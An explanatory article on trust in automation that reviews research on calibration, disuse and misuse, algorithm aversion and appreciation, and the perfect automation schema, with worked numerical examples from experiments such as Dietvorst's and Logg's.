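# Trust in autonomous systems: why people distrust machines that perform as well as humans

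## What it means to trust a machine

Trust in automation is a research field within human factors, the study of how people work with machines. It examines how people decide whether to let a machine act, or whether to follow its advice, when they cannot check everything it does. The machines include autopilots, factory controllers, robots, self-driving cars and programs that give advice. People may refuse to use a machine even when it does a task as well as they do, or better. Operators in some paper mills, for example, rejected automated controllers and lost part of the benefit. People can also rely on a machine too much. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

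### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in Automation*, a review by Lee and See (2004), gives the field's most common definition of trust. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. Vulnerability means that the individual stands to lose something if the agent fails, so trust is not at issue when nobody depends on the agent.

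Other researchers define trust as a willingness to expose oneself to risk, or as the act of doing so. Lee and See prefer "attitude" because of a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. The behaviour here is reliance, which means letting the machine act or following its advice. Reliance depends on many things besides trust, such as workload and a person's confidence in their own skill. If trust meant reliance, a pilot who switched on the autopilot out of exhaustion would count as trusting it more than a rested pilot who flew manually.

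In everyday life, trust and reliance do not always go together. A driver in an unfamiliar city may rely on a navigation app she no longer trusts, because it has already been wrong twice that day but she has no map and nowhere to stop. Another driver may trust cruise control completely but leave it off for a two-minute trip because switching it on is not worth the effort.

Trustworthiness is how far a machine deserves trust, given what it can do and under what conditions. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, warns that people often confuse this property of the machine with the user's trust in it. Five of the seven attributes Sheridan lists describe the machine: statistical reliability, usefulness, robustness, understandability, and whether it signals what it will do next. The other two, familiarity and dependence, describe the user's relation to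 it. Sheridan also notes that the field has no agreed definition of trust, and his own definition measures trust by whether people intend to use a machine or actually use it. Studies of "trust" therefore do not always report on the same thing.

Some critics would drop the concept of trust in automation altogether. Lewis, Sycara and Walker, in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, cite the charge that it is a "folk model" that no experiment could refute. They also concede that most studies relate a machine's reliability directly to how much people use it, often without measuring trust. On their account, trust is worth measuring only if it predicts use better than reliability alone does, which is possible only if something besides reliability influences trust.

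### What people judge in a machine

Lee and See divide the information that supports trust into three kinds. *Performance* is what the machine does, now and in the past. *Process* is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it, and whether the user is using it for that purpose. A lorry driver choosing a navigation app could ask how often its routes have been good, whether it accounts for live traffic, and whether its makers designed it for lorries. The last question matters because an app with an excellent record among car drivers may still send a lorry towards a low bridge.

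The headings correspond roughly to the ability, integrity and benevolence that people look for in each other. Purpose is harder to match to benevolence, since a machine has no goodwill. Lee and See argue that a machine's purpose reflects its designers' intentions, which users can take into account if somebody tells them what those intentions were. People also draw conclusions about one heading from another, for instance by inferring a sound method from a good record. Trust tends to be sturdy when it rests on several headings, but can collapse quickly when it rests on only one.

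The evidence is much stronger for performance than for process or purpose. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a literature review for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, reports that when operators said they trusted a machine, they meant something closest to expecting it to be competent. For process and purpose, Lewis and colleagues find mostly correlations between questionnaire answers and use. This makes it harder to explain why people refuse a competent machine, unless their idea of its performance differs from its actual record.

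Trust also varies between people and between moments. Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a review also titled *Trust in automation*, went through 101 papers containing 127 studies, all of them experiments in which people used an automated system to reach a goal. They arranged the sources of variation in three layers:

- **Dispositional trust** is a person's general tendency to trust automation, before meeting any particular system. Age, culture and personality are among the influences on it.
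- **Situational trust** depends on the circumstances of the moment. A driver may trust a car's automation on an empty road and not while overtaking in bad weather.
- **Learned trust** comes from what a person knows about the system. Some of it precedes use, and comes from the media, acquaintances or the manual; the rest develops during use.

A small road study described by Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) in *Trust in automated vehicles* illustrates the third layer. Fifteen drivers tried adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, for the first time. They read the relevant part of the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Their understanding of the system came to exclude limitations they had read about but never met on the road. By then their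 trust was stable, but it was based on one route. Walker and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure experience by the variety of situations a driver has met, rather than by hours or kilometres.

They also find Hoff and Bashir's distinction between situational and learned trust too blurred, because people learn about a system by encountering it in situations. They propose a simpler division between the expectations people bring to a machine and the adjustments they make as they use it. The three layers are still a convenient way to sort causes, as long as nobody expects to measure each one separately.

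### Disuse, misuse and calibration

The standard terms for errors in reliance come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). They define disuse as the "neglect or underutilization of automation" and misuse as overreliance on it. Disuse means not relying on a machine when doing so would give better results, and misuse means relying on it when not doing so would give better results. The paper-mill operators are an example of disuse, and the crew of the Royal Majesty are an example of misuse. Disuse can occur even when company policy or regulation requires people to use a device. Lewis and colleagues mention operators who "creatively disable" such devices. Parasuraman and Riley also use the term abuse for cases where managers and designers automate a function without due regard for the people who must work with the result.

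They found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers ignore how rare the event is that the alarm should detect. Suppose that a fault occurs in one hour out of 10,000, and that an alarm catches 99 percent of faults and goes off wrongly in 1 percent of fault-free hours. In a million hours, the alarm will catch 99 of 100 faults and give about 10,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in a hundred is real, although the device is "99 percent accurate" by either measure. An operator who stops responding has correctly learned that most of the alarms are false. Whether ignoring them is also disuse depends on how the harm from a missed fault compares with the effort of a hundred needless checks.

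Misuse is just as hard to establish from a single bad outcome. Experimenters have often taken missed faults as proof that operators had grown complacent. The EUROCONTROL review reports a reanalysis by the engineering psychologist Neville Moray, who argued that operators in the best-known of these experiments probably divided their attention almost optimally. It is sensible to check a highly reliable system less often, and even the best schedule of checks will miss some faults. Proving misuse therefore requires evidence that a different way of dividing attention would have worked better overall.

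Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the machine's trustworthiness. Overtrust is more trust than the machine warrants, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is less. Trust can be low and still well calibrated, as when a person expects little of a poor machine. The air traffic controllers in the EUROCONTROL review also seem well calibrated. They rely on a conflict alert with known reliability problems, but they understand its limits and see what they gain from it.

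Lee and See add two refinements. *Resolution* is how much trust changes when the machine's capability changes. Trust has poor resolution if someone trusts an excellent system only slightly more than a mediocre one. *Specificity* is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the machine as a whole. A driver can be right to trust a car to keep its lane on a motorway but not at roadworks, and a single overall rating of trust would hide the difference.

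Overtrust tends to lead to misuse and undertrust to disuse, but not always, because reliance has other causes. The driver with the faulty navigation app may know exactly how unreliable it is and still follow it. Researchers' aims have changed along with the vocabulary. Much early work on everyday technology aimed to raise trust so that people would adopt new products, whereas *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) treats the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible warning sign.

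### From control rooms to AI advice

In 1975, Thomas Sheridan suggested that trust might govern how people deal with machines, as it governs how they deal with each other. Experiments came later, beginning, according to the EUROCONTROL review, with the doctoral research of Bonnie Muir, who worked in Moray's group in Toronto and published her theory in 1987 and 1994. Muir combined two accounts of trust between people. In Bernard Barber's account, we expect others to carry on as before, do their job competently, and put our interests first where duty requires it. In John Rempel and colleagues' account of close relationships, trust rests at first on predictable behaviour, then on a belief that the partner is dependable, and finally on faith, which goes beyond the evidence.

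Muir expected trust in machines to pass through the same stages. In Muir and Moray (1996), *Trust in automation. Part II*, operators supervised a simulated industrial process. Theories of trust between people captured some important aspects of their behaviour, but the order of the stages was reversed, with faith mattering early and predictability late. Lee and See explain this by the information people have at each point. A new operator has a written description of what the machine is for but no record of how it performs, so trust has to start from purpose, whereas trust in a new acquaintance usually starts from how that person behaves.

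Another weakness of the analogy is that trust between people runs in both directions. Each person knows that the other is forming a view of them, and acts accordingly. In an experiment that Lee and See describe, participants running a simulated pasteurisation plant could hand over control of a pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. The same program ran the pump in both cases. Participants who thought that others saw them as less trustworthy were more willing to hand over to the supposed operator, but this belief made no difference to their willingness to hand over to the automatic controller. One possible explanation, which Lee and See report, is that people may feel that they share responsibility with a colleague but keep all of it when they work with a machine.

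The concepts spread from process control to robots and cars, which must deal with situations nobody programmed them for, and then to software that gives advice. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) think researchers now apply calibration too widely, to medical diagnosis, law enforcement, investment and the answers of language models. Calibration requires that somebody can tell which outputs were correct. In their example, a hiker asks a program which of two paths is shorter, gets the right answer, takes that path, and is hurt in a storm with no shelter. The advice deserved trust on the question of distance, but that does not settle whether taking the path was a good decision. Benk and Sokol accept calibration for well-defined problems. Their objection is strongest where goals are unclear or no answer can be checked, and in those cases it is equally hard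 to test whether a machine performs as well as a person.

### What "performs as well" means

A machine performs as well as a person when the two achieve equal average results on the same task. Making sure the task is the same can be difficult. We learn little from a robotaxi's crash rate, for example, until we compare it with that of human drivers on similar roads. Even when their averages are equal, the machine and the person can make different kinds of error, such as missed tumours and false alarms, which do unequal harm. They can also make errors on different cases.

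Suppose a doctor and a program each read the same 1,000 scans and each get 50 wrong. On the 60 scans of patients with metal implants, the program makes 40 errors and the doctor makes 5. On the other 940, the program makes 10 and the doctor makes 45. A doctor who followed the program only on scans without implants would make just 15 errors, a benefit that can't be seen from the two totals alone. The doctor is right to distrust the program on scans with implants, but ignoring it on the others too results in 35 more errors.

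## When people prefer a human to an equally good machine, and when they do not

People prefer a human to an equally good machine mostly when they have watched the machine make mistakes, or when they think the task calls for something a machine lacks, such as attention to one patient's circumstances. In experiments where participants know nothing yet about a forecasting program's record, usually half or more of them choose the program over a person.

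*Algorithm aversion* means preferring a human's judgement to that of an algorithm that performs at least as well. *Algorithm appreciation* means giving advice more weight when told it comes from an algorithm than when told the same advice comes from a person. An algorithm in this literature may be a simple formula or a large AI model.

According to *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, some scholars speak of aversion only when the algorithm is recognisably the best option, while others use the word whenever people disapprove of an algorithm that might be superior. A patient who chooses her doctor over an untested diagnostic program is averse only in the looser sense. Studies that use the looser definition will tend to find more aversion.

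### Choosing between a model and a person

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduced the term and reported five experiments. The paper starts from the old puzzle of why professionals and lay people resist statistical formulas, which in most studies predict outcomes such as academic success more accurately than people do. In a review of 136 studies of health and behaviour, the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average.

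In the first experiment, 361 people at a university laboratory played the part of business school admissions officers. They saw details about each applicant, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience, and predicted the applicant's percentile rank among classmates. The ranking combined grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of the first employer and later success at work. A statistical model built from the records of hundreds of past students also predicted each applicant's rank from the same information.

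Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned after each one how the applicant had actually done. Another saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the outcomes, a third saw both their own and the model's, and a fourth saw no forecasts beforehand. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for all ten of the next applicants, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. The model's forecasts would have earned participants $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for their own.

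Two further experiments gave the model a much larger lead. Online participants estimated where a US state ranked, from 1 to 50, in departing airline passengers, using facts such as its population rank and its number of major airports. A perfect answer paid $1, less 15 cents for each rank of error. People's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. *Reproducing the original findings*, a recount of the original data, gives the choices in the larger of these two experiments:

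| What participants saw beforehand | Participants | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 267 | 54% |
| Their own forecasts and the outcomes | 261 | 60% |
| The model's forecasts and the outcomes | 253 | 44% |
| Both | 255 | 42% |

In the airline data, seeing the model at work cut the share of people who chose it from 57 to 43 percent, while seeing their own errors made no measurable difference. The drop was steeper in the admissions task. Kluver's *Algorithm Aversion Review* gives rough figures for all the experiments together: 60 to 70 percent chose the model before seeing it work, and 20 to 40 percent did afterward, a wider gap than in the airline data.

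Of the participants who saw both forecasters, 83 percent saw the model do better. Even these participants chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison. The pattern also held when the human forecaster was an earlier participant rather than the person choosing. People lost confidence in the model after seeing its errors but mostly kept their confidence in the human, whose errors were larger.

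In the airline experiment, about one participant in seven switched away from the model because they had seen it err, but four in ten of those who saw it err still bet on it.

### How much weight people give to advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, arrived at what looks like the opposite result. Their participants did not have to choose between forecasters. They made an estimate, received advice, and then made a second estimate. The measure is the *weight of advice*, which is the fraction of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

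weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight of advice is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they fully adopt it. Suppose someone guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 143 pounds, receives the advice "163", and changes the guess to 152. The weight of advice is (152 − 143) / (163 − 143) = 0.45. If the person had changed the guess only to 149, it would have been 0.30.

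In the first experiment, all 202 participants received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off the true figure. Participants who read that an algorithm had produced it gave the advice an average weight of 0.45, compared with 0.30 among those who read that it was the average estimate of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm only averaged people's estimates.

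The gap was similar in other tasks. When participants predicted the position of songs in the next week's Billboard chart, the weights were 0.37 for the algorithm and 0.21 for people. When they predicted how attractive, funny and enjoyable one stranger would find another, the weights were 0.38 and 0.26. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, mostly recruited through a society for the study of decision making, to guess the result of this last experiment. On average, the researchers expected participants to give more weight to people.

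People who give an algorithm more weight than a person may still give it too little, so algorithm appreciation can go together with disuse. In an additional experiment, participants received an estimate either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that combined the estimates of 314 people. One stranger's guess is about as good as one's own, so the most accurate policy is to average the two, which gives the stranger's guess a weight of 0.5. An average of 314 guesses is so much better than a single guess that participants should have adopted it, with a weight of 1. They gave the person's estimate a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, so they fell further short of the best weight for the algorithm than for the person.

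Professional experience did not help. Logg and colleagues gave 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public the photograph and three forecasting questions, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the EU by July 2017. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. However, three questions are a small test of forecasting skill, especially as the advice on one of them was badly wrong.

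### Why the two results are compatible

Logg and colleagues never showed participants how the algorithm had performed, so their results are best compared with the groups in Dietvorst's experiments who had not seen the model perform. Those groups either preferred the model or were evenly split. Logg and colleagues remark that other authors often cite *Algorithm Aversion* as proof of a general dislike of algorithms, which its data do not support.

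People's choice also depends on whether the human alternative is themselves or someone else. Most of Dietvorst's participants compared the model with themselves, and people tend to discount anybody's advice in favour of their own opinion. To separate this tendency from distrust of machines, Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without a practice round. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88 percent based their pay on the algorithm, compared with 66 percent when the alternative was their own estimate.

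The studies also measure different behaviors. A person who moves 45 percent of the way towards an algorithm's advice has used it considerably. But if the same person had to choose one source for every forecast, they might well choose themselves, and the experiment would record a rejection. Later studies found that people use a model more when they have some control over its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), 51 percent of people chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 74 percent when they could adjust them.

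Experience with an algorithm that sometimes fails does not always make people use it less, so seeing errors cannot be all that matters. In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues asked people to predict over 40 rounds whether a share price would rise or fall, with the help of a program that was right 70 percent of the time. Participants who followed their intuition usually did worse than the program. With feedback after every round and money at stake, participants became better judges of their own ability, and their aversion decreased. The gap in accuracy between person and program may be easier to see over 40 rounds of right or wrong answers than over 15 percentile forecasts.

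Experience had the opposite effect in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), in which participants competing in a market could let an algorithm set their prices. Between 45 and 86 percent did so, depending on the stage and version of the experiment, and the share fell as the game was repeated. More people adopted the algorithm when it only recommended prices than when it set them. The decline may not reflect aversion, because prices were perfectly collusive when both competitors used the algorithm, so each participant's gain from it depended partly on what the rival did.

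Studies with money at stake have often found no aversion. In *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing*, Germann and Merkle (2023) let young adults tie their earnings to either a human fund manager or an investment algorithm. The participants cared about returns and had no strong preference for a human or an algorithm. Such an average can hide differences between people. *Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence* also compared human and algorithmic fund managers, and found that about as many participants leaned towards the algorithm as against it.

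Cost can also outweigh accuracy. *Worse Than Human?* (2022), a law journal article on whether consumers prefer human or algorithmic decision-makers, reports that people often preferred the algorithm, and that relative costs and benefits affected their choice more than relative accuracy did. A consumer who picks a slightly less accurate human to save money is not showing distrust of the algorithm. Experiments that leave out price can't measure how often this happens.

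People can also distrust a machine in ways that a count of their choices doesn't show. Participants in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* agreed with advice from an algorithm as often as with advice from a human, but they accepted it more slowly. A statistical model of their response times suggests that they needed more evidence before accepting or rejecting the algorithm's advice. In a busy clinic, this hesitation would take time even if it never changed a decision.

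### Tasks that people want a person to do

People resist machines more in some kinds of work than in forecasting and price prediction, where somebody can eventually check the answers. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Task-dependent algorithm aversion*, found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective, such as dating advice, than for those that seem objective, such as financial advice. People became more willing to let an algorithm do a task when the researchers described it in more objective terms.

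The song and matchmaking experiments by Logg and colleagues need not contradict this. The algorithm kept its advantage in both, but participants were making predictions that could be right or wrong, about a chart position or another person's opinion, rather than consulting their own taste. Logg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people relied on friends more than on recommendation programs when choosing books, films and jokes for themselves.

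Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence*, found that people were less willing to use or pay for medical care when a machine provided it. They attribute this to *uniqueness neglect*, people's fear that a machine will overlook what is particular to them and treat them as an average case. The resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unusual than others. It disappeared when the care was described as personalised, when it was for somebody else, or when the machine only supported a human doctor.

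The fear of uniqueness neglect, that a machine will overlook what is different about a patient, is sometimes reasonable. A program that uses twelve measurements cannot take account of a thirteenth, and a doctor in the room might. The fear is mistaken when the program already uses the relevant details, or when the doctor's adjustments for individual patients make the diagnosis worse on average. The fear makes people value machine care less, but a large enough lead in accuracy can make up for it. When participants in these experiments could choose between a more accurate machine and a less accurate human, they preferred the machine.

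People resist machines most stubbornly when the decision is a moral one. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, ran nine studies that included driving, legal, medical and military decisions. Participants objected to machines making these decisions even when the outcome was good, and the objection was associated with a belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel. Limiting the machine to an advisory role reduced the objection somewhat. This preference is hard to call a mistake. A person who rejects the better forecaster in a forecasting task loses money, but people may reasonably want a moral decision to come from someone who understands what is at stake and can answer for it, even if a machine would decide the same way.

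Uncertainty about the outcome may also matter. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* reports that Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti found people accept a higher risk of very bad forecasts in return for a better chance of very good ones, especially in uncertain settings. Human forecasters vary more than algorithms, so they appeal to anyone hoping for a near-perfect answer, even when the average error is the same. But this cannot explain the 2015 experiments, because participants in the airline task thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right.

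### What 163 studies show together

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, tried to explain these findings with one account. They propose that people prefer AI to a human only if they see the AI as more capable than humans at the task and see personal treatment as unnecessary. Otherwise, they prefer the human. The account therefore predicts aversion to a machine that seems only as good as a person, because it does not meet the first condition.

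Qin and colleagues tested the account on 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They expressed each result as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the average responses to AI and to humans divided by the standard deviation of the responses. Positive values favour AI. The average was 0.27 where both conditions held (95 percent confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37) and −0.50 elsewhere (−0.63 to −0.37). If responses follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly picked response to AI is more favourable than a randomly picked response to a human about 58 percent of the time when *d* is 0.27, and about 36 percent of the time when it is −0.50.

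The supplement by Qin and colleagues separates the combinations of the two conditions. With eight outliers removed, the results are:

| AI seen as more capable | Personal treatment seen as necessary | Results | Average *d* (95% interval) | Expected range for 80% of new studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 106 | 0.27 (0.17 to 0.37) | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | 27 | −0.43 (−0.54 to −0.32) | −0.67 to −0.19 |
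| No | Yes | 181 | −0.36 (−0.47 to −0.25) | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | 92 | −0.47 (−0.64 to −0.31) | −1.12 to 0.17 |

The last column shows that the account predicts individual studies only loosely. Even where both conditions hold, a new study could easily find mild aversion to AI. The row most relevant to why people reject capable machines is the one where AI seems more capable but people still want personal treatment. In that row, people consistently prefer humans, but the finding rests on only 27 results from 14 samples.

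The supplement also has evidence about the distinction between objective and subjective tasks. Thirteen coders rated how much logical reasoning and how much emotion each kind of decision involved. Qin and colleagues then sorted the results by three pairs of factors: reasoning with the need for personal treatment, emotion with the perceived capability of AI, and reasoning with emotion. None of the pairs significantly predicted when people preferred AI. This suggests that people attend less to the type of task than to whether they think the machine can do it. It does not refute Castelo and colleagues, because reasoning and emotion are not quite the same as objectivity and subjectivity.

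Capability in this analysis means perceived capability. According to MIT Sloan, the business school of one of the researchers, a group of coders rated how capable AI seemed in each setting. Nobody compared the machines' accuracy with that of the people. If a program diagnosed a disease better than doctors did, but the coders thought doctors were better at it, the study would count as one with a less capable AI. The average of −0.50 therefore can't be read as a measure of disuse, because it combines responses from people who reject a better machine with responses from people who rightly prefer a better human.

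To tell those groups apart, an experiment must separate beliefs about ability from dislike of machines, as *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) set out to do. Participants judged answers to objective and subjective economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. They did not systematically favour the human answers. People who can read an answer have less need to judge its quality by its source.

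Qin and colleagues found that appreciation was greater for physical robots than for software, and in studies where each participant judged only the AI or only the human. It was also greater when researchers measured attitudes instead of behaviour, so people may speak more favourably of a machine than their use of it would suggest. Appreciation was greater in countries with low unemployment, and aversion was greater in countries with high education levels and internet use. People who fear for their jobs may well resent AI, but countries with low unemployment differ from others in many ways, so comparing countries cannot establish that.

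### Moral advice from a language model

The articles in this meta-analysis date from 2022 or earlier, before most people had used a chatbot that explains its answers in ordinary language. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) tested one such model, GPT-4, in the area where resistance had been strongest. They used 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers. GPT-4 wrote its own answers, using one of Appiah's columns as a guide to style.

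A pilot study first checked whether the answers were comparable. Its 187 participants included members of the public, business students and a small panel of clergy and academics. They rated the two sources about equally useful without knowing who or what had written each answer. When they had to pick one answer from each pair, they picked GPT-4's 57 percent of the time. This comes closer than most studies to comparing an equally good human and machine, although an answer that readers find useful is not necessarily morally right.

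In the main experiment, 642 people saw the dilemmas in one of three ways:

| What participants saw | Preferred the human |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only, with a choice between a human expert and an AI such as ChatGPT | 72.6% |
| Both answers, with their sources | 53.2% |
| Both answers, without their sources | 46.3% |

The last two rows isolate the effect of the label. Telling people which answer came from AI moved about seven in a hundred choices to the human. The much larger drop from 72.6 percent is harder to interpret because the question also changed. People who saw only the dilemma said whom they would like to hear from, while people who saw the answers said which one would be more useful to the reader. Someone could want to talk to a human and still think the machine's answer was better.

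Seeing GPT-4's advice made people more favourable to it, whereas seeing the statistical model's forecasts had made Dietvorst's participants less favourable to the model. Dietvorst's participants could see how far each forecast was from the business school applicant's true percentile. Moral dilemmas have no correct answer to check against, so the people reading GPT-4's advice could judge only whether it seemed sensible, and fluent advice usually does, whether or not it is good. The result gives some reason to expect less aversion as people read more AI advice, but no assurance that their trust will be better calibrated. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the experiment cannot show how people would respond to the more capable systems that have followed it.

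### How far remedies reduce the aversion

Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 89 results from 32 experiments that tried to make people less averse to algorithms. The average effect was 0.23, which is small by convention. Changing the setting in which people encounter the algorithm worked better, with an effect of 0.55, than changing the person or the algorithm. Capogrosso and colleagues recommend further tests of two inexpensive measures: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, and describing the task in more objective terms.

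Some remedies instead correct a belief about algorithms. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) attribute some of people's reluctance to use algorithmic advice to the assumption that algorithms, unlike people, cannot learn from their mistakes. Participants in Dietvorst's earlier research also rated humans as better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If a program does learn, telling people so corrects the misunderstanding. If it is a fixed formula, the assumption is correct, and it might be more useful to point out that human forecasters often don't improve either.

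The two approaches affect calibration differently. Accurate information about a program gives people a reason to use it when it is good and to avoid it when it is not. A count of satisfied users or a change of wording could increase the use of a poor program as easily as a good one, and an average reduction in aversion does not show which has happened. The same applies to default settings. *Worse Than Human?* found that people tended to stay with whichever decision-maker, human or algorithm, they had been given at the start, so an organisation that makes its algorithm the default may increase reliance on the algorithm without changing what people think of it.

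## High expectations and the reaction to a machine's errors

In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants lost confidence in a statistical model after watching it err, but mostly kept their confidence in human forecasters who made larger errors. A common explanation is that people hold machines to a higher standard than each other. They expect a machine to be right almost every time and forgive it less when it is not. Researchers call this pair of attitudes the *perfect automation schema*. In psychology, a schema is a set of beliefs about how a kind of thing behaves, which people apply to a new example before they know much about it.

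Some writers present the schema as established fact. According to *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022), people tend to start by assuming that automation is perfect, and any error quickly erodes their trust. The paper mentions a pilot who expected that pilots would probably switch off an automated system after one mistake and lose the advantage it gave them. The experimental evidence supports some parts of this account much better than others.

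### How an expectation could turn into distrust

The proposed mechanism begins with a person expecting near-perfect work from a machine. When the machine makes an error, the person is surprised, and so notices and remembers the error better than the many correct answers. Trust then falls below the level that the machine's record warrants.

The high expectation may come from hope as much as from evidence. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* suggests that people focus on what they stand to gain from a new technology. Many ChatGPT users, for example, trusted its answers before learning that it sometimes invented references.

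Suppose the manager of a sorting office expects a machine to read 99 percent of handwritten addresses correctly and a new employee to read 85 percent. Both read 85 percent correctly. The machine falls 14 points short of the manager's expectation, while the employee performs as expected.

The 14 points explain why the manager's opinion of the machine drops further than her opinion of the employee. They do not explain why it should drop below 85 percent. Suppose that her initial expectation counts for as much as ten letters' worth of experience, and that she then watches the machine read 20 letters, 17 of them correctly. A sensible new estimate of its accuracy combines the two:

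(9.9 + 17) / (10 + 20) = 0.90

The same calculation for the employee gives (8.5 + 17) / (10 + 20) = 0.85. The machine has disappointed the manager, but she still rates it above the employee and slightly above its real record. As she sees more letters, her estimate for the machine will fall toward 85 percent.

She will trust the machine too little only if she gives its errors too much weight. If each of its three errors counts three times in her memory, her estimate becomes (9.9 + 17) / (10 + 17 + 9) = 0.75, which is ten percentage points below the machine's record. The schema therefore combines the claim that people expect more of machines than of other people with the claim that they react to a machine's errors more harshly than its record justifies. An experiment can support one claim without the other.

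Some research suggests that people weigh a machine's failures and successes unequally. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* cites studies in which people blamed automation for bad outcomes but were reluctant to give it credit.

But frequent errors do not always lead to distrust. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, participants worked on three flight-simulation tasks at once, two by hand and one with automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, participants relied on it too much, whether it was right 87.5 percent of the time or 56.25 percent. Participants whose automation switched between the two levels every ten minutes relied on it more appropriately. In a 1997 follow-up, Singh and colleagues found that making the failures more conspicuous did not change the result. They suggested that everyone began with the same level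 of trust, and that the changes in reliability gradually reduced it.

### Soldiers in photographs

Much of the early evidence for the schema comes from experiments by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs. Each student saw about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US army post, with each slide shown for about three quarters of a second. About half the slides contained one soldier, sometimes easy to see and sometimes well hidden. After each slide, the students took as long as they liked to decide whether it had contained a soldier.

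They had help from a program called a contrast detector, which the researchers said scanned each photograph for contrasts that suggested a human being. If it detected a probable soldier, the word "present" appeared with a red circle. Otherwise, "absent" appeared with a green circle.

In one of the earlier experiments, half the students expected to receive the detector's verdicts, and the other half expected those of the previous participant. The instructions said that the helper was not perfect. Before starting, the students predicted how many errors their helper would make on the 200 slides. The average prediction was 14 for the detector and 46 for the person, equivalent to accuracy rates of 93 and 77 percent. Guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time.

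This is good evidence that people can expect more of a machine than of a person. But 93 percent is well short of perfect, and the person was another student with no special skill at the task.

In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) found that students at first considered the detector trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, the students distrusted even reliable versions of it, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. Rieger, Roesler and Manzey (2022), summarising this line of research in *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, report that people trusted the machine more than a human helper before any failure, but trusted it less and considered it less useful than the human after one.

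That reversal is the strongest support for the second claim, because disappointment alone would only bring the two ratings closer together. Most of the students also acted on their distrust by choosing to earn rewards for their own decisions rather than the detector's, even after learning that the detector had done far better.

When the procedure changed, students relied on the detector too much. The students who rejected it had seen its verdict only after recording their own decision. In another experiment, the students saw the verdict first and knew that the detector was right 60, 75 or 90 percent of the time. They answered incorrectly on 27 percent of the slides that the detector got wrong and on 13 percent of those that it got right. Dzindolet's group used the first figure to measure misuse and the second to measure disuse, and concluded that misuse was now the greater problem. Both figures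 include mistakes that the students would have made without help, so they do not show how many errors the detector caused. Even so, a fixed belief about machines cannot by itself explain why students rejected the same kind of machine in one procedure and relied on it too much in the other.

### Turning the schema into a questionnaire

If the schema causes trust to fall steeply, people who hold it strongly should lose more trust after an error than people who do not. In *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (2015), Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues wrote the first questionnaire to test this. One part measured *high expectations* of how well automation performs. The other measured *all-or-none thinking*, which *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes as the belief that automation either works perfectly or does not work at all.

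In two studies, participants answered the questionnaire, worked with automated aids that made mistakes, and reported how much they trusted them. People who scored high on all-or-none thinking lost more trust after errors, but people with high expectations did not. The two scores were only weakly correlated, so a person could easily have one attitude without the other. Merritt and colleagues concluded that all-or-none thinking might be the better measure of the schema.

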